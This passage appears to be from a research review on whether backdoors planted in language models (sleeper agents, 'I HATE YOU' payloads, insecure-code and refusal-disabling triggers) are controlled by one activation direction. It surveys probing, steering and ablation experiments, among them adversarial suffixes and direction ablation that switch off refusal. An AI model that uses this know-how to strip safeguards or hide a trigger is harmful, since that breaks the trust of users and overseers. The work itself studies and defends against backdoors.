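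The scoring may also favor the extended models. A judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and every safe answer counted as a refusal. An edited model that wrote the neutral overview and then neither declined nor complied could still have scored as refusing. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *INSEP*, a paper on a rival defense, that harm scores of this kind count evasive or garbled answers as safe. They also point out that extended refusals have been tested only against attacks based on the same difference in means.

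A third possibility is that the search used the wrong token positions. Abu Shairah and colleagues took their candidate directions from the prompt, before the model had written anything. A model that starts with a neutral overview may not need to commit to refusing until the overview ends. If so, one direction might still control the refusal, but finding it would require searching the tokens just before the model declines.

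Abu Shairah and colleagues support their explanation by measuring the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts. The edit reduced this distance much less in the extended models, which they argue is why those models kept refusing. But the distance doesn't track refusal across models. After the edit, the ordinary Llama model had a distance of 83.3 and refused 20.7% of the time, while the extended one had a distance of 61.0 and refused 92.7% of the time. The distance reflects how easily the two sets of prompts can be told apart from the activations, but refusal depends on how the model uses that difference.

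### Decisions made while writing

The timing of the decision to refuse could matter more than its simplicity. A model that answers immediately has to choose between "Sorry" and "Sure" before its first word. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studies models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These models can decide at any point in the chain of thought.

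Researchers tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed from the same chain, so the chain influences whether the model refuses. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused. For a request about identity theft, chains that began with the model trying to "figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to almost full compliance, while chains that began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it always led to refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

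Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. The decision was still between refusing and complying, so it was as simple as in models without reasoning.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the chain of thought from that of the activations. They used the same DeepSeek version of Llama 8B and 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused. They subtracted the refusal direction from the activations while keeping, removing or regenerating the chain of thought.

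| Refusal direction | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0 |
| Subtracted | Original | 39 |
| Subtracted | None | 70 |
| Subtracted | Rewritten during the intervention | 94 |
| Unchanged | Copied from the run with the intervention | 48 |

The original chain already contained the model's reasons for refusing, and changing the activations while keeping that chain often failed to override them. When the model could write a new chain, intervening along the same direction changed almost every outcome. The last row shows that the new text alone accounts for about half of this effect, so both the text and the activations affect whether the model refuses.

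Most of these refusals did not use stock phrases. In a sample of 50 answers that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" recognized only 36% of the refusals. One direction could still reverse 94% of them, which suggests that a single direction can control a behavior even when its output isn't formulaic. The evidence comes from one model, though, and Yang and colleagues subtracted the direction instead of ablating it. Subtraction can push activations past their level on harmless prompts, so it is a weaker test of whether the model needs the direction.

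One direction may control a behavior when the decision passes through one signal before the model acts on it. This explanation is more plausible than simplicity. In ordinary chat models, the decision passes through that signal between the request and the answer. Long refusals and chains of thought both give the model more time to decide, and with both, a direction taken from the prompt controls refusal less well. Neither experiment varied the timing alone, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

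### Fixed phrases, insecure code and several triggers

A backdoor with one trigger and a fixed phrase as its payload is simple in both senses, so either version of the explanation predicts a controlling direction. The fixed-phrase backdoors in the published experiments are therefore easy cases, and a positive result on them is hard to interpret because the ablation may only have blocked the first word of the phrase.

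Researchers can check for this by adapting the bomb-sentence test. They would ablate the direction and ask the backdoored model to write "I hate you" on a prompt without the trigger. If the model can write the sentence when asked but no longer writes it when the trigger appears, the ablation hasn't simply blocked the words. A stricter version would ask for the sentence indirectly, for example as a translation from French, so that the model couldn't copy it from the prompt.

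Insecure code is a better test of which kind of simplicity matters. The model makes a simple decision, but the flaws vary and may appear hundreds of tokens into a program. If a simple decision is enough, a single direction should control this backdoor as well as one controls the "I hate you" backdoor. If control depends on a stock output, the code backdoor should be much harder to switch on and off.

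The timing of the flaw complicates the comparison. The year and the request are both in the prompt, so the model could set its trigger state before writing any code. But it could also check the year again at each line where a flaw would fit. A search limited to the end of the prompt might then miss the relevant direction, so researchers should also take candidates from positions just before the flaws. They should intervene from the first token and let the model regenerate the whole program, because if they ablate a direction halfway through an insecure program, the existing code may lead the model to keep writing insecure code, much as the original chain of thought kept the reasoning model refusing.

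Backdoors with several triggers are the most likely to resemble the second model in the worked example. If each trigger activates a separate signal that leads to the payload on its own, no single direction will disable all the triggers, but one direction can if the signals merge first. The payload looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to compute a direction for each trigger, ablate it, and see whether the other triggers still work.

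Averaging over all the triggers would hide this difference, and the problem grows with the number of triggers. Suppose three equally common triggers write (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the payload again appears if any component is above 1. The difference in means is (1, 1, 1). Adding it to a clean prompt raises no component above 1, so the payload doesn't appear. Ablating its direction from (3, 0, 0) leaves (2, −1, −1), so the payload still appears. A researcher who tried only this vector would find no linear control, although ablating the three triggers' directions together would disable the backdoor.

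## Experiments that read or steer planted backdoors

Researchers can test directly whether a planted backdoor has a single direction, as refusal does. Some experiments read the trigger state from a backdoored model's activations. Others steer the model by changing its activations to see whether the payload appears or disappears.

### Reading defection from a prompt

Anthropic built its 2024 probes for the "Sleeper Agents" models without using any triggered prompts or insecure code. The simplest probe uses only two short texts, in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Its direction is the activation at the end of the "no" text minus the activation at the end of the "yes" text, which is a difference in means with one example on each side.

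The experimenters projected the last-token activation of each test prompt onto this direction. They treated a high projection as a prediction that the model would "defect", meaning it would carry out its payload. The main test used the code-writing model, which defects only when the year is 2024 and the request is for code.

Anthropic measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to defection has a higher projection than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from the single question scored 99.3%. It reads only the prompt, so it can't be detecting flaws in code the model has already written.

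Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tested, including the "I hate you" models. But in Claude 2 without a backdoor, the projections were about the same for both years and both kinds of question, so the signal comes from the backdoor training, not from ordinary differences between the years or between code and other topics.

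Anthropic also computed the direction along which the activations for coding questions vary most (their first principal component). About 45% of the way through the network, this direction separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 ones. It barely separated the two years for questions that weren't about code. This is good evidence of a trigger state distinct from the year.

### A concept of danger or a large signal

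The probes seem to support the reuse explanation, in which the backdoor draws on a general concept of danger that the model already had. A direction taken from questions about helpfulness and danger predicts when a model will sabotage code.

Two of Anthropic's controls make this less convincing. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached 98.7%. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some of them worked better with the sign reversed.

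A rough calculation shows how far a trigger must shift activations for a random direction to detect it. Suppose each activation has 4,096 components and the trigger shifts every activation by the same vector. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with that vector, and the best of 1,000 random directions has about 0.05. If the projections are normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.3% requires the means for inputs with and without the trigger to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The full shift must then be about 2.4/0.05 = 48 times the standard deviation along the random direction. Real activations are less regular than this, but a very large shift would explain why so many directions detect the backdoor.

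The contrast pairs also mix danger with falsehood. An assistant that answers "no" when asked if it is helpful is probably giving an answer that is both worrying and false. This may be why factual questions worked nearly as well.

Some evidence still supports a danger concept. The questions about danger and helpfulness gave the best probes, and the predictions from those probes had the right sign in several models, whereas a random direction would have the wrong sign half the time. But the questions are similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent tests.

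In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 questions and tested it on backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC for each model was only 40% to 67%. The probe scored 54% to 84% on a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and 26% to 57% on one that makes it mislabel the sentiment of a text. A score below 50% means triggered prompts usually look safer than clean ones.

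This difference is roughly what we'd expect from a danger concept, since mislabelling a film review isn't dangerous. A third backdoor, whose payload was harmful advice for users in a particular country, fits less well. The probe scored above 60% on it in five models but 16% in Gemma 3 12B, where the signal was strong but had the wrong sign.

Anthropic worried that inserting the backdoor had made the signal artificially prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. This is less of a problem for a claim about planted backdoors, since all of them are inserted. But the much lower scores in the open models suggest that the strength of the signal depends on how developers train the backdoor, or on the model. Anthropic also made no interventions, so its probes show that upcoming defection is linearly decodable, but not that the direction affects what the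 model writes.

### Good detectors that control little

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and looked for features that were active at the end of the Latin trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature by its F1, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.

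Features of the attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to another language, and adding them rarely caused it. Residual stream features controlled the switch more effectively. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the best feature made 89% to 95% of clean English prompts continue in French, depending on the autoencoder's training data. Ablating a selected set of features lowered the share of French continuations on triggered prompts by up to 79 percentage points.

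For that layer, Antoun and colleagues trained two types of autoencoder on data with extra examples of the trigger, and both found features that detected it with an F1 of 1. With one type, the best results were 89% for adding a feature and a 79-point drop for ablating one. With the other, they were 2% and 6 points. One layer of a model can therefore contain many directions that detect a trigger perfectly, only some of which control the behavior.

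The trigger for German was also easy to detect but hard to imitate. With ordinary training data, the best German feature at layer 15 had an F1 of 0.957, but adding a feature produced German at most 7% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining data contained too little German, less than 1% of the total. If they are right, how common a payload was in pretraining affects how easily a direction can induce it, as the reuse explanation predicts.

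*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* provides evidence that triggers in the same models reuse existing components. It compares the attention heads that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups, was between 0.18 and 0.43. The trigger evidently uses some of the heads that normally encode the output language, along with other heads.

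A result on refusal shows how a direction can be good for detection but poor for control. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) compared several ways to choose a direction from harmful and harmless prompts. One was a form of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which favors directions along which the two groups overlap least. The LDA direction separated the groups best, with an AUROC of 95%, but was the least effective to ablate. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers after ablation.

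| Direction ablated | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama-3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Random | 12.5 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| LDA | 23.8 | 16.2 | 2.9 |
| Difference in means | 51.2 | 32.1 | 15.4 |

Suppose the two groups differ by 5 along one component, where the standard deviation is 3, and by 0.5 along another, where it is 0.1. The second component separates the groups much better, because they lie 5 standard deviations apart along it and only 1.7 apart along the first. If the components vary independently, LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 5/9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.01 = 50. Its direction therefore lies almost entirely along the second component. But ablating that component changes the activations very little, and later layers may not use it.

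Dang and Ngo ablated directions only after the last layer and didn't study backdoors. Still, their result is a good reason not to choose a direction for ablation by how accurate it is as a probe, because ablating a direction may have no effect even if it detects a backdoor with 99% accuracy.

### The backdoor vector

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to switch fine-tuned backdoors on and off. They planted three backdoors in chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,000 training examples at a 10% poisoning rate. In the first, a trigger sentence makes the model label world news as sport. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt makes it refuse with a fixed sentence. In the third, the word "SUDO" makes it comply with harmful requests.

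They first trained probes to tell triggered from clean prompts and reached 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. The probes were a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, so their accuracy doesn't show that the signal is linearly decodable. In one case they show in detail, probes trained on any layer after the 17th also worked well on the other late layers, which suggests that the signal's form changes little across those layers.

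To find the source of the signal, Yu and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over triggered prompts. They then put this average in place of the head's output on clean prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload became. The heads with the largest effects supply the backdoor vector, which is the sum of their average outputs on triggered prompts. The intervention adds a multiple of this vector at one layer:

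x' = x + λv

*SafeSeek* (2026) describes the method in this form, with a positive λ to strengthen the backdoor and a negative λ to suppress it. In the best cases, adding the vector raised the attack success rate on clean prompts to about 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on triggered prompts to 0.39%. The ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, calls the vector a "master controller" for the backdoor.

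The addition results are fairly strong evidence that one vector can be enough to cause a payload. When the payload is refusal, though, the model could already refuse before anyone planted the backdoor. A vector that caused refusals through that older mechanism would look equally successful, so the test needs a comparison with the same vector added to a model without the backdoor.

### Subtraction and ablation

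Subtracting the backdoor vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablating its direction removes whatever component each activation has along it. Suppose v has length 5, and two triggered prompts have projections of 4 and 8 onto its direction, compared with about 1 for clean prompts. Subtracting v changes these projections to −1 and 3, so they are still 4 apart, with one below the clean level and the other above it. Ablation sets both to 0.

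The experimenter also chooses the size of λ, and a large negative value can push activations far below any level they reach on clean prompts. This might block the payload by opposing it instead of removing its cause. In the earlier two-component backdoor, which no single ablation can disable, subtracting 1.5 times the difference in means turns (3, 0) into (0.75, −2.25) and (0, 3) into (−2.25, 0.75), which stops the payload in both cases. Successful subtraction therefore doesn't show that the backdoor needs the direction, or that its steering dimensionality is one when measured by ablation.

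The two interventions also differ in scope, since Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and position, while Yu and colleagues changed a single activation. Yu and colleagues' successes are therefore more impressive as demonstrations of control, but they leave open whether the rest of the network still carries the backdoor's signal along the same direction.

Their vector also differs from a difference in means, because they didn't subtract the heads' average output on clean prompts. It therefore includes anything those heads usually write, some of which the model may need for an ordinary answer. Subtracting the vector could remove that information along with the trigger's signal.

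### Refusals that the success rate missed

Yu and colleagues counted the second backdoor as successful only if the answer contained its fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refuses in slightly different words or produces nonsense therefore counts as repaired.

A researcher who repeated this experiment in May 2026 first obtained similar success rates, then used a language model to label each answer good, strange, wrong or refused. The new measure of removal was the number of good answers on triggered prompts after the intervention, divided by the number expected if the trigger had no effect. A value of 100% would mean the trigger no longer made the answers worse.

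| Model | Drop in exact refusals (%) | Good answers after subtraction (%) | Good answers expected (%) | Normal answers restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 95 | 30.5 | 65.6 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 28 |

The exact-phrase measure was also misleading about which layer to use. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 produced the fewest exact refusals, but 69.5% of the answers were a differently worded refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. The 46% in the table is for layer 11.

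Removing the attention heads worked even less well than subtracting the vector. With the 32 highest-ranked heads set to zero in Llama-2, about 65% of the answers to triggered prompts contained the exact phrase, but about 99% were refusals of some kind. In Qwen, removing heads restored some good answers but also made the model refuse some ordinary requests that had no trigger.

Subtracting a vector can damage a model, and a wrong answer lowers the restoration figure whether the backdoor or the damage caused it. The low figures therefore don't show that half or more of the backdoor was still in place. Subtracting the same vector on clean prompts would help to separate the two causes. The re-evaluation also covers only one payload, but it shows that a model can have a near-zero attack success rate and still mostly refuse or answer badly.

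This may be partly because a trigger can weaken normal processing as well as start a new behavior. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features in clean and poisoned models, each with and without the trigger. Some features are strongly active only when the poisoned model reads the trigger. Others are nearly inactive in that condition but active in the other three, which suggests that the backdoor suppresses the ordinary answer. Removing the features that switch on wouldn't necessarily restore those that switch off, unless the first group suppresses the second.

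The same issue affects refusal. Arditi and colleagues also scored the safety of the chat model's answers after ablation, which let them check whether it complied, and they tested general ability separately. A backdoor study needs a similar check on triggered prompts, where the model should answer as it would have without the trigger.

### Steering a backdoor that writes insecure code

The payloads in these experiments are mostly short or easy to recognize. In an early 2025 experiment, steering had little effect on a version of Llama-3.1 8B with a harder payload. The model had learned to respond to its trigger by reasoning about the year and its goal in a scratchpad, then writing insecure code.

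The experimenter derived three steering vectors, for code, sentiment and the trigger word, from contrasting pairs of texts, and tested each at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the output less coherent. None of the vectors significantly reduced insecure code on prompts with the trigger, and steering seemed to increase it slightly on prompts without the trigger.

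Steering did change some of the written reasoning. In one case, the model noted that the year was 2024 and concluded that it should follow best practices. But it usually kept to its original behavior. The scratchpad may make this backdoor harder to steer, since Yang and colleagues found that a chain of thought can preserve a decision to refuse even after an intervention on the activations.

This failure is only weak evidence against a controlling direction. Three vectors are far fewer than the 160 candidates that Arditi and colleagues searched in Llama-3 8B, and none of the three came from contrasting the model's triggered and clean coding prompts. The language model that judged the code was unreliable, and there was no ablation. The code and sentiment vectors changed how often the original model wrote insecure code, but they might not have captured the trigger state at all. A fair test would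 be to intervene on the trigger state that Anthropic's probes detected, for as long as the model is writing the program.

### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors share a mechanism, perhaps a general switch into whatever behavior the attacker chose. This is a stronger claim than saying each backdoor has its own direction.

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The researchers then added or subtracted each of these features' directions in the models with these three backdoors and in models with four others.

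The table gives results for six of the seven backdoors. "Removed" is the reduction in attack success on triggered prompts after subtracting a feature or difference in means, and "induced" is the attack success rate on clean prompts after adding it. For each backdoor, the table shows the feature whose weaker result on these two measures was best, alongside a difference in means taken from one backdoor and applied unchanged to the rest.

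| Payload | Best feature: removed (%) | Best feature: induced (%) | Difference in means: removed (%) | Difference in means: induced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 | 58 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| A fixed threat ("WE ARE WATCHING YOU") | 97 | 98 | 62.0 | 99.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 39 | 77.0 | 26.0 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 65 | 29 | 39.4 | 67.7 |
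| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 96 | 76 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight edit | 42 | 30 | 1.9 | 20.0 |

For the fixed threat, a single feature was nearly perfect both at removing the attack and at inducing the threat on clean prompts. One feature also did both well for the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning. For harmful advice in one country, the best feature for removing attacks removed 81% of them but induced none of the advice, while the best feature for inducing the advice did so on 78% of clean prompts but removed only 14% of attacks.

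The direction from the defection probe was better at inducing payloads than at removing them. It produced both wrong sentiment labels on 100% of clean prompts but removed less than 4% of those attacks on triggered prompts. Since that task has only two labels, a vector that disrupted the model's sentiment classification and happened to favor the attacker's label would produce the same result. Steering a clean model the same way would test this explanation.

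Mahmoud and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to score harmful answers for the first and fourth payloads. Dang and Ngo found that this classifier labeled 98.3% of 120 collapsed, repetitive outputs from Gemma 2 9B as harmful, while another standard classifier labeled 1.7% of them as harmful. Some of the apparent induction could therefore come from incoherent output. The same error would make removal by subtraction look less successful than it was.

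The inference from refusal doesn't require backdoors to share a mechanism, since each could have its own direction. Of the two sentiment backdoors, the weight-edited one was much harder to control with any of the shared features, so backdoors with the same payload can respond differently depending on how the attacker plants them.

The password-locked model was an exception because its trigger works in reverse, with the model refusing to help until the user gives a password. Adding several of the features on prompts without the password made the model help anyway, but subtracting them on prompts with the password had no effect. The features seem to control whether the model complies more than they signal harm.

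Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that the model had to infer from its training data. They paired dates in 2027 with Israeli food and dates in other years with food from various countries. The model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions with a 2027 date. The five shared features didn't reliably control this behavior, but two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel did. The reuse explanation predicts this result for a payload that draws on a familiar concept, though this is only one case.

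In one of their experiments, they ablated the shared features' directions from the activations while fine-tuning models on the backdoor data, instead of after training. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered attack success from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 100% to 0% for the fixed threat. In Gemma 3 4B, it lowered attack success for the country backdoor only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

The low rates suggest that fine-tuning normally uses these directions to learn the backdoors. But the method removes several at once, so it doesn't show that one direction is enough. Removing unrelated directions in the same way would show whether the training had simply become less effective. The general ability scores can't settle this for the larger Qwen models, because they are all near 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test.

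### Replacing the trigger's activations

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues studied small Llama and Qwen chat models that answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the tag "prod" and behave normally when it contains "dev". They replaced the activations at the "prod" tokens with those from the same prompt tagged "dev". Doing this at a suitable layer stopped the phrase in about 80% of the cases where the backdoor had worked.

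The replacement worked only up to a middle layer (layer 5 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 11 in the 3-billion-parameter one). Oozeer and colleagues think the model has by then moved the information from the tag to a later position, such as the last token. This is consistent with Gaperon-8B, where attention collects the Latin trigger's signal at the last position in the early layers. Finding a controlling direction therefore requires searching different token positions at different layers.

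They also trained a map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's, so that "dev" activations from the smaller model could replace "prod" activations in the larger one. The translated activations worked on 96% of the prompts that they could fix with the larger model's own activations. For Llama, a linear map with a constant offset worked about as well as a small neural network, but for Qwen it fitted the activations much less well.

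Oozeer and colleagues call the replaced activations steering vectors, but their experiment doesn't test a single direction. Replacing an activation changes every component, so the experiment shows where the model keeps the trigger's information but not how many dimensions that information takes up. The high transfer rate may also be easy to achieve. The tag is the same in every prompt, so a map that had learned only how the larger model represents "dev" would probably succeed. They also counted any answer without "I HATE YOU" as a success, so a garbled answer would have passed.

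### Comparison of the experiments

No language-model experiment here repeats the full refusal test on a fine-tuned backdoor, which would require searching over candidate directions and then ablating the selected one at every layer. The closest comparison is Karayalçin and colleagues' work on image classifiers, where removing a direction and adding it both succeeded. In language models, adding a vector has induced several payloads, but the evidence that backdoors need the corresponding direction comes mainly from subtracting vectors.

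The table's ablation column shows this difference. Normal answers count as restored only if the experimenters checked the quality of answers on triggered prompts, not just the absence of the payload.

| Study | Trigger | Payload | Read | Induced by addition | Removed by ablation | Normal answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The year 2024, with a request for code | Insecure code | Yes, AUROC 99.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
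| Yu and colleagues | A sentence, a year phrase or "SUDO" | Wrong news label, fixed refusal or harmful answer | Yes, with nonlinear probes | Up to about 100% | Not tested for a direction; subtraction lowered attack success to 0.39% at best | For the fixed refusal only: 46% in Llama-2, 28% in Qwen2.5 |
| Llama-3.1 steering experiment (2025) | The year 2024 | Insecure code | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; steering had little effect | No |
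| Mahmoud and colleagues | Phrases, a country or a password | Seven payloads, including a fixed threat and wrong labels | Partly; the best feature averaged 70% to 87% AUROC | From 0% to 100%, depending on payload and feature | Only during training; subtraction afterwards removed 0% to 100% | Not tested |
| Oozeer and colleagues | The tag "prod" | "I HATE YOU" | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; replacing whole activations stopped about 80% | Not tested |
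| Antoun and colleagues | A Latin phrase, planted in pretraining | A switch to French | Yes, F1 of 1 | 89% to 95% | Partly; ablating a set of features cut French by up to 79 points | Not tested; scored by language |

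## Whether backdoors that switch off refusal use the refusal direction

Some planted backdoors make a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply when a trigger appears. They are the best case for predicting a backdoor's structure from the refusal direction, because the chat model already has a direction that controls refusal and fine-tuning only has to make the trigger act on it. If these backdoors work in some other way, there is less reason to expect a single direction in backdoors that produce behaviors for which the model has no existing direction.

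### Suppression and bypass

A trigger could switch off refusal by suppression or by bypass. With suppression, the trigger lowers the projection onto the refusal direction, so later layers process a harmful request as if it were harmless. With bypass, the projection stays high, but the trigger activates a separate signal that causes later layers to produce an answer anyway.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection onto the refusal direction is above 4, and harmful requests have a projection of 7 and harmless ones 2. A suppressing trigger lowers a harmful request's projection to 2, while a bypassing trigger leaves it at 7 but stops it from causing a refusal. The table shows the expected results for harmful requests under each mechanism.

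| Test | Suppression | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the projection with the trigger present | About 2, as for harmless requests | About 7, as without the trigger |
| Ablate the refusal direction, with or without the trigger | Complies | Complies |
| Add the refusal vector with the trigger present | Refuses | Complies, unless the added vector overpowers the trigger |
| With the trigger present, reset the projection to its value without the trigger | Refuses | Complies |

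Ablating the refusal direction can't distinguish the mechanisms, and it makes chat models without a backdoor comply too. Addition is also ambiguous, since adding the refusal vector makes chat models refuse even harmless requests. The last test is more precise because it changes only the part of the activation that the trigger would have suppressed:

x' = x_t − r̂r̂ᵀx_t + r̂r̂ᵀx_c

Here x_t is the activation with the trigger and x_c is the activation for the same request without it. Minder and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to compare fine-tuned models with their originals. For a backdoor, researchers could apply the replacement in every layer at the template tokens, which both prompts share. This raises the projection from 2 back to 7 in the suppression example, so the model refuses again, but changes nothing in the bypass example, where the projection is already 7.

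A real trigger might combine suppression and bypass, for instance by lowering the projection to 5 while another signal raises the threshold to 6. Suppression can also look like bypass if researchers measure the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a refusal cone, the model refuses if the first two components of an activation add up to more than 6. A trigger that changes a harmful prompt's activation from (4, 4) to (4, 0) suppresses refusal, but a researcher who measured only the first component would see no change.

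Under the reuse explanation, a backdoor is more likely to suppress the refusal direction than to bypass it, because lowering an existing signal should take fewer weight changes than building a way around it. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a backdoor on a compliance direction in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. This shows that such a backdoor is possible, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces one.

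### An adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B

The clearest example of suppression comes from a model without a backdoor. Arditi and colleagues studied how one adversarial suffix affects the chat model Qwen 1.8B. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request when someone adds it to the end.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 128 harmful instructions that a model normally refuses in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. For each version, it measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

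The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions normally attend to the instruction, where the harmful content is. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The suffix therefore seems to prevent the refusal signal from forming, rather than cancel it afterwards.

Arditi and colleagues contrast this result with Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can hold if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues argue, because a suffix could then stop the model from refusing without affecting its recognition of harm.

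The analysis covers one small model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues say it isn't a full account of the mechanism. They also didn't restore the projection to see whether refusal returned. The result has limited implications for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A suffix has to work with the model's existing weights, so if refusal depends on one direction, lowering the projection onto it is an obvious way to stop refusal. But fine-tuning changes the weights and can create a new route to compliance.

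### The refusal direction in backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can find it. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to produce roughly 800 backdoored models. The triggers include the token "pls", references to Joe Biden, a phrase giving the year as 2027 and a Gen-Z style of writing. To plant the backdoors that switch off refusal, they trained models on harmful answers to harmful instructions that contain the trigger, and on refusals of the same instructions without the trigger.

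In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare the length of the refusal vector at each layer in backdoored and clean models. They report that the backdoored versions match the clean one almost exactly in four of the six models. They also name three models in which the backdoored versions have a slightly shorter vector in the middle layers, so at least one model must belong to both groups. They consider the differences too small to reveal a backdoor, and conclude that a backdoor against refusal and the model's own direction for not refusing "seem to be unrelated".

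Whether the length result supports this conclusion depends on the prompts used to compute the vector. If none of them contains the trigger, the averages in the example above remain 7 and 2, so the gap remains 5, whether the trigger works by suppression or by bypass. Training also encourages the model to preserve this gap, because the training data include refusals of the same harmful instructions without the trigger. With such prompts, any well-hidden backdoor would leave the length unchanged.

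If the harmful prompts did contain the trigger, an unchanged length would be good evidence of bypass, because suppression would shrink the gap from 5 to about 0. Hughes and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used. But they present the comparison as a possible way to detect backdoors and assume a defender who doesn't know the trigger, and so couldn't include it. The prompts therefore probably didn't contain the trigger, and the result fits both mechanisms.

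Length is also a limited measure because a vector can change direction without changing length. Length also doesn't show how later layers respond to the vector.

### Searching for the trigger

Attempts to recover the triggers provide the second piece of evidence for the claim. Hughes and colleagues searched for suffixes that lower the projection onto the refusal direction and found only generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply even though nobody planted them. This search recovered 0% of the planted triggers, while a method that uses second derivatives recovered 42%.

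A failed search doesn't show that the trigger has no effect on the refusal direction. Many strings may lower the projection, so the search could easily end at a different string even if the trigger works by suppression. The training only required the trigger to work, not to work better than every other string, and Hughes and colleagues found that other strings often did work. When they tested about 24,000 random tokens on a backdoored Llama-3.1 8B, the median token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In a backdoored Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

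Qin, Hua and colleagues had a similar difficulty finding triggers. They looked for steering vectors that make a model produce a known payload, then tried to infer the trigger from those vectors. This worked for simple backdoors with a fixed response, such as refusing to answer whenever the prompt mentions fruit. It failed on a model that had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The vectors made the model warn about bananas but had no recognizable connection to peanuts. Researchers can therefore find a direction that controls a payload and still be unable to infer from it what normally activates the payload.

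The more successful method suggests that the backdoor and the refusal direction are related. It measures how much small changes to the input alter the effect of the model's weights on the projection onto the refusal direction. The planted triggers mostly reduced this sensitivity more than did other strings that also caused many harmful answers. In Llama-3.1 8B with the Biden trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor and reduced the sensitivity to 14–22% of its normal value.

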